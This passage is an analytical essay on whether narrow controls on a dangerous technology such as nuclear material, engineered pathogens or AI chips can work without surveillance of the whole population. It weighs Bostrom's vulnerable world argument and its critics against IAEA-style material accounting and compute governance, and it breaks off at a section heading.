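# Does Controlling One Dangerous Technology Require Surveillance of the Whole Society?

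## What it means to control one technology, and how far monitoring can reach

Domain control is the policy of placing strict rules, monitoring and enforcement on one technology while leaving other activity alone. The best-known case is nuclear energy. Since the 1960s, international inspectors have checked that governments do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs, but they do not inspect unrelated activities such as farming or telephone networks. Some writers on security now want similar controls on biological weapons, or on very large AI training runs, the computations that produce a new AI model. Critics doubt that hidden violations can be found without watching everyone, and they doubt that a narrow control will stay narrow.

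At a power reactor, an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts the fuel rods, compares the total with the operator's books and checks that the seals are intact. An undated IAEA summary lists 24,800 seals in use and 1,563 surveillance cameras connected to nuclear facilities. The cameras are there to monitor the fuel, and the inspector's notes don't cover people who live near the reactor.

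The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the opposite extreme in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Every citizen wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a device that continuously uploads video and sound from cameras and microphones facing in several directions. Software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing, and a human officer reviews anything suspicious and can send a drone or the police. Bostrom uses the tag to illustrate very intensive surveillance and makes no overall judgment about whether anyone should build it. He estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, covering everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

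### Why single out a technology at all

The case for domain control starts from the offence-defence balance. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains it as the ratio of what an attack costs the attacker to what protection costs the defender. If an invader has to spend three times as much as the country it invades, the ratio is 3:1 and defence has the advantage. A ratio of 1:2 gives offence the advantage.

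*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a rule for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Those that favour defence should spread widely, and those that favour offence and could also cause a catastrophe should be restricted. Both conditions for restriction matter because many things, such as a brick thrown at a shop window, favour the attacker without threatening many lives. The paper's main examples are biological and digital. An engineered pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a cure. Power and water systems run on old software that operators often cannot patch without stopping the plant. A web browser with frequent updates is easier to defend, so the rule would not treat all software alike.

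The evidence for the rule is weaker than its wording suggests. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises only the possibility that some future technologies will be much easier to weaponise than to defend against, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a single study for the view that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity.

The forum essay's author also disputes the premise that a technology has its own offence-defence balance. In the essay's invented example, a mountainous country enjoys that 3:1 advantage against an invader who wants half its territory. If the invader wants all of it, the country's small population has to spread out along every front, and the ratio falls to 1:1 even though the weapons are the same. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar point about AI, that one system can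 favour offence in one field of application and defence in another.

To control only the dangerous uses of a technology, a regulator has to list specific activities rather than just "AI" or "biotechnology". The more finely the list defines them, the more the regulator may need to know about what people are doing with otherwise legal equipment. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* proposes that governments clamp down on offence-dominant capabilities and let beneficial AI "mostly flourish". But AI would have to pass through a central authority before the public could use it, and that authority would build in limits or monitoring so that a medical research program could not help anyone design a bioweapon. Because AI is a general-purpose technology, its beneficial uses would come under a good deal of supervision too. A reply to the post objects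 that a handful of people with a monopoly on dangerous weapons would abuse everybody else. This objection is about who should hold power, and it would apply even if enforcement were easy.

### From fuel rods to everyone

Many kinds of monitoring fall between tracking fuel rods and making everyone wear a freedom tag. The scale below orders them from narrowest to broadest.

| Rung | What the monitor observes | Everyday example |
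|---|---|---|
| Materials | Amounts of a substance, or numbers of an item | A jeweller weighs the workshop's gold at closing time |
| Facilities | Places where the controlled work goes on | A food inspector walks through a restaurant kitchen |
| Suppliers and customers | Who sells a sensitive input and who buys it | An American pharmacy asks for identification before selling certain cold medicines |
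| Licensed persons | People whose work gives them access | A school runs a criminal-record check on a new teacher |
| Suspects | Named individuals whom some evidence points to | Police tap a phone under a court order |
| The whole population | People in general | Roadside cameras log the number plate of every passing car |

The first four rungs make up targeted monitoring, which covers only things, places and people connected to the controlled technology. The last rung is population-wide monitoring, the routine observation of people whether or not they are connected to the technology.

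Proposals seldom call for monitoring at only one level. Bostrom's partial measures against biological attack include better tracking of key materials and equipment, stricter know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers, and background checks on staff in certain laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to know where high-end AI chips are (materials) and cite companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA and refuse those that match known pathogens (suppliers and customers). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also describes monitoring DNA synthesis as a measure that could reduce some biological risks at small cost.

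Surveillance of suspects can be limited to very few people, because police choose them individually. Markus Naarttijärvi gives a Swedish example in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). An act from the early 1970s let the authorities tap the phones of foreigners whom they believed to belong to a terrorist organisation but could not deport. It usually covered between zero and three people a year. But police first need a reason to suspect someone. Controls on the technology itself may provide one, such as a refused DNA order or a gap in the fuel count. If they don't, the lead has to come from an informant, from luck, or from watching a great many people who have done nothing wrong.

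Breadth also differs from intrusiveness. A phone tap records everything one person says on the line, while a roadside camera records only the number plate and time for every driver who passes. How many people a level of monitoring reaches depends on how common the controlled item is. Checking every buyer of enriched uranium involves a handful of organisations, but checking every buyer of batteries would involve nearly everyone, so monitoring "suppliers and customers" would amount to population-wide monitoring.

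### Hidden work, and what gives it away

Inspectors can count a reactor's fuel rods because someone has told them the reactor exists. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls nuclear material undeclared when a state's agreement requires it to report the material and place it under inspection, and the state has not done so. Undeclared activities are nuclear or nuclear-related work that the state should have reported but did not. For any technology, declared activity is work that the operator has reported to the inspecting body, and undeclared activity is controlled work that the operator has not reported.

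Undeclared work can happen at a site that is already under inspection. The glossary gives the example of an operator who secretly puts extra uranium into an inspected reactor, irradiates it until some of it has turned into plutonium, and then removes it. In that case, the inspector at least knows which building to watch. A plant in an unmarked warehouse is harder to detect, because checking a state's declaration for errors does not reveal what it omits. The IAEA treats checking the *correctness* of a declaration and checking its *completeness* as separate tasks.

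Even when states grant it wider access, the IAEA takes much longer to establish that they have no undeclared nuclear material than to check what they have declared. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 states had both a full inspection agreement and an Additional Protocol in 2024. The protocol, based on a 1997 model, gives the agency wider information and access. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of these states. For 61, it could confirm this only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether any undeclared material existed. This does not imply that those states were hiding any.

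Two features of a technology make hidden work easier to find or prevent. The first is a chokepoint, a scarce input or supplier that anyone doing the controlled activity needs. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes one in frontier AI, where a small number of firms in one or two jurisdictions control access to the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, which let the states that secured it enforce rules on others. Governments can sometimes create a chokepoint. Bostrom suggests that a country could have a few closely monitored providers make DNA to order, instead of letting anybody buy a DNA synthesis machine.

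The other feature is a signature, an observable trace of the activity, such as particles, heat, power use or a pattern of purchases. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that a huge AI project in the American desert would be easy to observe by satellite. A signature is useful only if someone is looking for it and can tell it from the traces of lawful work. A chokepoint can work even if nobody spots the activity, but it fails against people who bought their supplies before the controls began or who find another way to make them.

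### Having to watch everyone, and ending up doing so

There are two doubts about controlling a single technology. The necessity claim is that hidden violations can be found only by monitoring the whole population. If it is true, it applies from the first day of the control. The widening claim is that institutions tend, over years, to extend a control introduced for one purpose to others. This can happen even if the control worked well while it was narrow.

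People often confuse the necessity claim with the widening claim, and then treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. If inspectors discover a secret enrichment plant from a few particles on a cotton swab, that is evidence against the necessity claim in the nuclear case, but it doesn't show whether the inspectors' powers will later serve some other purpose. If the drug squad starts using a wiretapping law meant for terrorists, that supports the widening claim, but the original law may have caught every terrorist it applied to. The two problems also need different remedies, and the remedies for one do little for the other. Someone worried about necessity wants better detectors and scarcer inputs, while someone worried about widening wants courts, expiry dates and limits on who may see the data.

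The claims overlap in one case. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* predicts that the cost of training an advanced AI system will fall quickly as methods improve, so enforcement will become more invasive and less effective the further the capability has spread. If so, the necessity claim could become true within ten years even if it is false today. If monitoring broadened in the meantime, an observer who saw only the result might call it creep, although a change in the technology would have caused it.

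Controls can grow in two ways. One is deepening, in which a control becomes more intrusive within its original domain. In the 1990s, after undeclared nuclear material and activities were discovered in some states under full inspection agreements, the IAEA set out to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. Its standard procedures do not apply to uranium still in the mine or the ore-processing plant, but a state that accepts the Additional Protocol must report on those mines and plants too. This put a real new burden on mining companies but changed nothing for people outside the nuclear industry.

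Spillover is the use of a control's powers or data outside the original domain. Most writers call it function creep or mission creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a small extension, but together the steps produce a different system that nobody openly debated. Spillover can occur without adding anyone to the records, for example if a regulator gave the tax office its register of AI-chip buyers.

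A real law can both deepen surveillance for an existing purpose and extend it to new ones. The Verfassungsblog essay tracks the growth of Swedish surveillance by how detailed a picture it gives of a person, how many people and matters it covers, and how far legislators have weakened the safeguards. More detail or weaker safeguards deepen surveillance if the purpose stays the same. Wider coverage could either deepen it or extend it to new purposes. In 2007 Sweden extended preventive surveillance beyond the few foreigners it could not deport, to counter terrorism and certain other crimes against national security. Tapping more people over terrorism served the old purpose, while including the other crimes added to it. Anyone who cites that law as evidence about domain control has to say which of these changes they mean.

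### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how reliable detection must be. The IAEA concedes that it cannot give absolute assurance. It aims to deter states through the risk of early detection, which is sensible when the potential violator is a government with something to lose. Bostrom's argument for much broader monitoring concerns people whom no punishment deters and weapons so destructive that failing to detect even one attempt may be unacceptable, so a detection rate high enough for nuclear inspections could be useless against them.

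Technologies also differ in the traces that hidden work leaves. A building full of AI chips draws a great deal of electricity, while a small biological laboratory may look like any other small laboratory, both from the street and on its invoices. Monitoring at the lower end of the scale may be enough when the traces are strong, but there is pressure to move up the scale when they are faint.

The last question is whether limits on a control hold. Innes (2001), in *Control Creep*, writing just after the September 11 attacks, described a deeply entrenched process by which the apparatus of social control spreads into one area of life after another. Bostrom quotes a similar worry from Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in homes that officials switch on only with a warrant and use scrupulously for many years. The cameras would still be there when less scrupulous officials arrived. But Bøge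 and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, warn against assuming that surveillance technology spreads by its own logic, and cite research that attributes creep to the inventiveness of the people who use the systems. If they are right, some controls will outgrow their limits and others will not, and the difference should depend on who had access to each system and what they wanted from it.

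## The argument that everyone would have to be watched

Bostrom makes the most careful case that everyone would have to be watched, starting from an invented history of the atomic bomb. The worry is older than his argument, and LessWrong's reference page *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version to a speech Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

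In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that physics had turned out differently and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. He calls this scenario "easy nukes" and asks what a government could have done in that case.

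A government could try to keep the danger secret. But Szilard couldn't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and then more people would know. If the president closed all the university physics departments, the expelled students would try to guess what the danger was, and some would guess right. Physicists abroad would discover it anyway.

The government could instead try to restrict the ingredients. It couldn't eliminate metal, but it could ban glassmaking and seize batteries. Even then, broken glass would remain in the countryside for years, and some people would hide batteries before the police arrived. Bostrom imagines the authorities enforcing the ban with paid informants, raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring and execution on the spot, while many cities still burn. He calls this the optimistic scenario, and in the pessimistic one, factions fight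 civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Strictly speaking, this is still domain control, but nearly everyone owns glass and batteries.

### From one bad invention to a vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at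 all confident that it is false.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot watch people closely enough to make serious crime virtually impossible, even crime that more than 99 per cent of the public strongly opposes. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few people, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

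Easy nukes would be a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that under these conditions the residual would almost certainly cause devastation. The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, but if they could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. Bostrom also describes worlds in which states gain by striking first, and worlds in which millions of people each do a little damage, but watching individuals is less central to those.

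Bostrom thinks that halving the residual would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. He finds it plausible that the residual includes more than one person in a million, which in 2019, with about 7.7 billion people alive, would have meant more than 7,700 people. Nobody knows how many such people would have to use a given technology to devastate civilisation. It might take one, or several hundred in several hundred cities. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely, so a number between one and ten is as probable as one between ten and a hundred. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, and that factor of two covers about a tenth of a range that spans three orders of magnitude, or a twentieth of one that spans six.

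He does allow for an indirect benefit, citing Persson and Savulescu's 2012 work on "moral enhancement". If people became slightly more benevolent, they might cooperate better and so support stronger government.

### Why narrower measures are not enough

Bostrom considers several less drastic responses and finds none sufficient as a general solution. Censorship can at best delay the threat, because somebody else will rediscover the idea. Restricting materials and equipment works very well against some threats, but it fails when too many parts of the economy need the ingredients, or when they are already widespread by the time someone has the dangerous idea. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught, even if the police catch every one of them. The remaining option is preventive policing, which means stopping the act before it happens.

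Whether control requires watching everyone depends on how common the ingredients are. Real nuclear weapons need a scarce one. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought a hardware store would stock almost everything needed for a crude bomb except the plutonium and high explosive. Energy isn't the obstacle either, since Nielsen estimates that the electricity equivalent of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000. The lack of plutonium is what stops amateurs, so inspectors don't need to monitor hardware stores.

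Even in its strongest form, the claim that everyone would have to be watched is conditional. It applies to a technology whose recipe has spread, whose ingredients are all ordinary goods, whose effects no affordable defence can contain, and which at least a few people who cannot be deterred want to use. If any of these conditions fails, something narrower than watching everyone might work. If a cheap vaccine stopped an engineered pathogen, for example, the pathogen either was never a Type-1 vulnerability or is no longer one. The argument is therefore strong partly because the definition of such a vulnerability already assumes that other protections have failed.

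Bostrom accepts much of this. He suggests beginning with partial solutions in the fields where black balls seem most likely. For biology, these include targeted measures such as supplier checks and the screening of laboratory staff. Such measures can work for a while because a new technique is often difficult to use at first. If only specialists in one type of laboratory can use it, vetting applicants for those jobs could noticeably reduce the danger for the first few years.

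But he warns that such measures cover only special cases and that the protection might be temporary, because vetting specialists no longer helps once the technique is easy enough for an average person. He also finds two weaknesses in the access rules that the United States has tightened since the anthrax letters of 2001. Countries do not coordinate, so a bad actor can look for one with laxer rules, and the rules still focus on samples of dangerous organisms, although information and technique matter more and more. Better rules could reduce both weaknesses without monitoring the public, but they would not be enough to control a technique that any amateur could carry out with ordinary supplies.

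### What the Panopticon would do, and what it would cost

For that worst case, Bostrom imagines the "High-tech Panopticon", the system built around the freedom tag. The "freedom officer" on duty may ask the wearer to explain, or to give a better view, before sending anyone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover the area, which includes most indoor spaces. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how such a system could be used.

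How well watching everyone would work depends on how long the weapon takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can tell them from lawful behaviour. For example, someone wiring a battery to a piece of metal could be building a weapon or repairing a torch.

In a note, Bostrom mentions a narrower version in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" have to wear the tag. This would be closer to targeted monitoring, but the signs used to choose people for the list may be unreliable. He thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public might well support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

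Bostrom claims that US$140 a head would come to less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He uses the $140 as a threshold and does not derive it from the price of cameras, data or salaries. At $140 each, the total for 7.7 billion people is about $1.08 trillion a year, so his claim is true only if world GDP is above $108 trillion.

| Measure of world output, 2019 | Approximate output | Share taken by $1.08 trillion |
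|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | A little under $90 trillion | About 1.2 per cent |
| Purchasing-power parity | About $135 trillion | About 0.8 per cent |

The claim therefore holds at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, but narrowly fails at market exchange rates. The parity figure probably makes the scheme look cheaper than it would be, since poor countries would have to buy imported cameras and chips at world prices.

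At $140 per person per year, the system would take 14 per cent of output in a country that produces $1,000 per head. Bostrom holds that, against a pathogen able to kill billions, not even one state could be left without the necessary controls, so richer countries would presumably have to pay for poorer ones. The budget would also buy very little human monitoring. If an officer cost $14,000 a year, the whole budget would pay for one officer per hundred people and leave nothing for the tags, so the estimate depends on software that seldom raises a false alarm. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. That may be right, but those savings would require using the system against crimes such as theft as well as weapons of mass destruction.

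### A reason in favour, short of a verdict

Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and policing, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report on one of his talks in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, presented him as making the case for mass government surveillance. He told the paper that his article "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and spoke of the "massive risks" of such surveillance.

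The reason supports only a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. It gives no independent support for watching dissidents or tax evaders.

Still, Bostrom's conditional claim is strong. He writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction in everyone's hands "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Critics cannot answer this claim just by showing that he stopped short of recommending the Panopticon.

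### Building it early and leaving it switched off

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build such a surveillance system after a real black ball comes into view. The system would take many years to build, and longer to win political support, while there might be only hours or days of warning. He imagines a top laboratory publishing a result in *Science* and, the next week, a blogger in search of readers explaining how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction.

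Bostrom suggests building the capacity in advance but using it far below its full extent. The fear about dormant cameras in homes, which he quotes from Sanchez, applies to this proposal. He accepts that a standby system has some of the drawbacks of a live one, and he himself calls it "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the overall risk of tyranny by forestalling a reckless one begun in a panic. Its designers could also require several independent parties to consent before the system operates. Even if the risk of tyranny did rise, he thinks the protection might justify accepting it.

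The reply that building a surveillance system now could prevent a worse one is plausible for a country that would otherwise build the worse one in a crisis. It is weaker for other countries, and Bostrom concedes in a note that even a system that worked as intended might inspire others that lack its democratic safeguards.

Standby also has a practical limit, because the system detects nothing until someone switches it on. It could help after the blog post, which the authorities can read too. It would not help against a lone chemist who found the recipe and told nobody, unless enough of the system was already running to detect the chemist. Under the necessity argument, guarding against that chemist requires live monitoring, so standby cannot serve as a compromise.

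### Do enough people want to do it?

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, distinguishes people who would use mass destruction as a means to an end from people who want it for its own sake. Governments can sometimes bargain with the first group. The second group is far smaller, and she expects its members to be less well connected and less competent. Only those who also have the knowledge and the means are dangerous. She also notes that terrible acts already look feasible yet keep not happening, so perhaps they are harder than they seem, or existing precautions work better than people think.

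This is a good objection to alarm about present technology. The best reply is that competence matters only while the task is difficult. Bostrom points out that both Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, and al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and a black ball would by definition remove much of what held them back. But he offers no count to support his one-in-a-million figure, which is a judgment about how much people vary. Brewer's point still largely holds for weapons that take a team a year to make, because the team has to recruit, buy supplies and keep quiet.

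Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, which is not a fixed group. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If expanding surveillance drifted towards totalitarianism, it could produce more such people, and governments might respond with more surveillance.

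The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is not evidence of how large its effect would be. Bostrom's arithmetic also suggests the effect would be small. If halving the residual lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly modest amount, which a highly effective system could more than offset. The same arithmetic suggests that deradicalisation, Ćirković's preferred remedy, would also have little effect, though he claims only that it would buy time.

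### Will destruction become easy?

Perhaps no black ball exists. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the costs of relying too much on governance. Nielsen calls the optimistic view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make society's extinction nearly inevitable, even if society stays as loosely governed as it is now. He says he implicitly believed this for most of his life but has come to doubt it.

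Nielsen's best argument for doubt is an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and take its oxygen. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the whole landscape alight. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but he uses the example to argue that ignorance of a danger is poor evidence of safety. The lack of any such accident so far is little reassurance, because very few arrangements of matter arise by chance, while a person who understands the science can look for the destructive ones.

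This shows that an easy means of mass destruction is conceivable given what we know now, but not that it is likely. The strength of Bostrom's reason for surveillance depends on how likely it is.

Ćirković would try to map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones in advance. He complains that Bostrom's urn metaphor treats invention as essentially random, although engineers develop technologies in steps from earlier ones. The map wouldn't need to be complete, just as a good car mechanic doesn't know every part but knows which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. Researchers could mark the dangerous branches and steer away from them. If the map worked, it would strengthen the case for domain control, because a government could secure a scarce ingredient before anyone knew why it mattered. But a good map would also help people who want to develop dangerous technologies.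 Bostrom warns more generally that assessing risks can spread dangerous information.

### Is the cure worse?

Brewer begins her case against ubiquitous surveillance by assuming that the system has good operators, works very well, has democratic consent and covers the whole world. Even then, she expects people to think less freely and behave more conventionally, and she dislikes relying on a single system whose failure would be a disaster. Without good operators, she thinks the risk of a lasting dictatorship would be much higher, and would-be mass murderers could pursue their aims by getting jobs inside the system.

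Bostrom lists many of the same dangers himself. He replies that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Ćirković, despite his worries, defends Bostrom here, arguing that the measures Bostrom discusses grow with the size of the threat. Nielsen observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet companies and intelligence agencies with such data seem to have done individuals much less harm than he would have predicted in 2000. This leads him to ask whether anyone could design surveillance that protects liberty, but he does not think it justifies trusting the Panopticon. He says it is not at all clear that any benefit would outweigh the drawbacks.

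These replies work best once a threat is known to be real. Before then, the benefit of a worldwide system has to be multiplied by the chance that a suitable black ball ever appears, and by the chance that the system would catch the person using it. The risk of tyranny doesn't depend on either chance, because the cameras and officers would be there whether or not the black ball came.

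## The argument that watching scarce materials, equipment and suppliers is enough

The opposing argument is that if every way to produce a dangerous result requires a scarce material, machine or supplier, inspectors can track that one thing and ignore everyone who never deals with it. Real nuclear bombs need something that hardly anyone owns, unlike Bostrom's imaginary bomb, which is hard to police because it uses common items such as glass and batteries.

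The argument dates back to the year after Hiroshima, when *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed a worldwide system of control. Five consultants to the US State Department wrote the report, and they based their plan on the fact that uranium is the only natural substance able to sustain a chain reaction. If clay or iron could do the same, they wrote, the problem of protection would be "vastly more difficult".

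### From a list of routes to a set of accounts

An analyst lists every known way to reach the dangerous result and what each requires, then looks for an item they all need. For example, nuclear bombs can use plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but both start as natural uranium. Suppose one recipe needs A and B, and another needs B and C. Watching B covers both. If somebody then finds a third recipe that needs only D, no single item covers all three, and inspectors have to watch the buyers of D as well. Each such discovery puts more people under observation, and a recipe that used only household goods would require watching everyone.

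Inspectors then keep accounts of the item they have chosen. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what the country produced and imported, subtract what operators say they used, and compare the result with the stock actually on hand. The figures below are for a hypothetical metal over one year.

| Entry | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400 |
| Plus production | 150 |
| Plus imports | 50 |
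| Minus declared use | 180 |
| Minus closing stock, as weighed | 408 |
| **Unaccounted amount** | **12** |

Suppose a store should hold 420 kg of a metal, but inspectors find 408 kg. The missing 12 kg could be stuck in the pipes or stolen, a clerk could have entered a delivery twice, or the scale could read about 3 per cent low. The inspectors reweigh the metal, compare the delivery notes with the seller's records and, if the gap remains, question the people who had access to the store. They don't need to investigate anyone else in the country.

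If a weapon takes 5 kg of the metal, 12 kg is enough for two weapons. An industry a hundred times larger, with no more accurate scales, could lose about 1,200 kg in the same way, enough for 240 weapons. The metal therefore has to be scarce enough that ordinary measuring errors stay small compared with the amount that matters.

The balance also covers only recorded metal. If a secret mine produces another 30 kg, the unaccounted amount is still 12 kg. If an operator declares 180 kg of use but uses only 170 kg and hides the rest, the hidden 10 kg doesn't show up either. Inspectors need an independent way to find producers and to check what happens to the metal after it leaves the store, because the balance only shows whether the declared figures add up.

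Equipment is harder to account for than material because using it doesn't use it up. If a company starts and ends the year with 1,000 AI chips, its accounts balance, whatever the chips computed in between. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare AI chips to uranium because both are hard to produce and possible to regulate. They note that the analogy is inexact, since a chip does the processing, which makes it more like a centrifuge that enriches uranium. They also acknowledge that finding a data centre doesn't reveal which AI models are running there. To reveal that, the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the computers, which raises privacy concerns. Tracking scarce equipment can therefore turn into tracking its users, although there may not be many of them.

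### Why the 1946 plan went beyond watching

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a group of consultants agreed unanimously that inspection alone would fail as long as governments could run their own nuclear plants. The work needed for power and the work needed for bombs are the same for much of the way, so an inspector would have to judge what the operator meant to do. The report gives an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a type of factory that enriches uranium. Even though uranium was scarce, they would have to check individuals as well as instruments, including where scientists, and probably students, were and whom they worked for.

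The consultants therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries and dangerous plants. Any other uranium mine would be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would seldom need to ask what anyone intended. As *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* puts it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." The consultants hoped to confine large-scale inspection to raw materials and avoid the unbearable burden of thoroughly inspecting a nation's whole industry. They thought the need for access might shrink as geologists ruled out one region after another.

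Governments never created the Authority. Later proposals for input control mostly leave ownership alone, so they need another way to distinguish forbidden work from permitted work. One way is to set a threshold so high that ordinary users never come near it. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, called for identity checks on foreign customers who rented enough computing power to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting that much computing power would cost at least $100 million, which is beyond the means of any private individual, university laboratory or start-up.

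### The same argument for AI chips

Their paper, the origin of much later work on controlling AI through its hardware, singles out four properties of computing power. Large AI projects are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. They are quantifiable, since an inspector can count them and measure their speed. Very few companies make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, adopts the same four properties and adds that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

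Sastry and colleagues also explain why they would not try to control AI inputs other than chips. Data and algorithms are very easy to copy, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. A government that tracked skilled researchers would soon intrude on their privacy and freedom of association. Chips are the easiest input to track without also monitoring people or ideas.

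They want controls to leave consumer hardware alone. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. The share has probably grown since, but a regulator who tracked only those chips would still have no reason to monitor anyone's laptop.

### What has to be true of the input

The method depends on there being few producers. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries. Some steps in making AI chips have only one supplier. Inspectors can start their accounts at the factory when there is a single maker, but with thousands they have to reconcile thousands of ledgers, and a buyer whom one seller turns away can try another.

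There must also be no easy substitute for the controlled item. In 1946, thorium was a partial substitute for uranium. It cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself, but someone who had diverted a fair amount of uranium could use thorium to make more bomb material. The consultants wanted to control both, so that controls on thorium would compensate for errors in accounting for uranium. Controls can also encourage substitution by making the original harder to get. Sastry and colleagues expect buyers who cannot get the best chips to use larger numbers of weaker ones, and countries under export controls to build their own supply chains. The Atomic Development Authority was supposed to research atomic explosives partly because inspectors need to know about a new method before they can look for it.

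The time it takes to build a weapon matters because inspectors don't weigh the stock every day. If they weigh it every three months, they may discover a theft three months late. That still leaves them at least nine months to find the metal if the thief needs a year to turn it into a weapon, but if the thief needs only a weekend, the accounts will help detectives afterwards without preventing the attack. A long process also leaves more to notice. The consultants thought that a secret programme big enough to be a threat would involve so many difficult steps, from the mine to the finished bomb, that nobody could hide all of it.

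Finally, control has to begin before the stock has scattered. If owners had put 30 kg of the invented metal in barns and cellars before the first inspection, the inspectors would start their accounts at 400 kg when the country held 430. The hidden metal would never appear as a gap in those accounts. Uranium and thorium had few commercial uses in 1946, so the consultants could hope to start with a nearly complete account.

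AI adds a difficulty that, according to Sastry and colleagues, has no obvious nuclear parallel. A person who reads a bomb design still lacks the uranium to build it, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, a person with moderate expertise can run the model without the enormous computing power used to train it. Copies of a dangerous model could therefore spread around the world even if regulators accounted for every chip.

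### Putting duties on the firms in the middle

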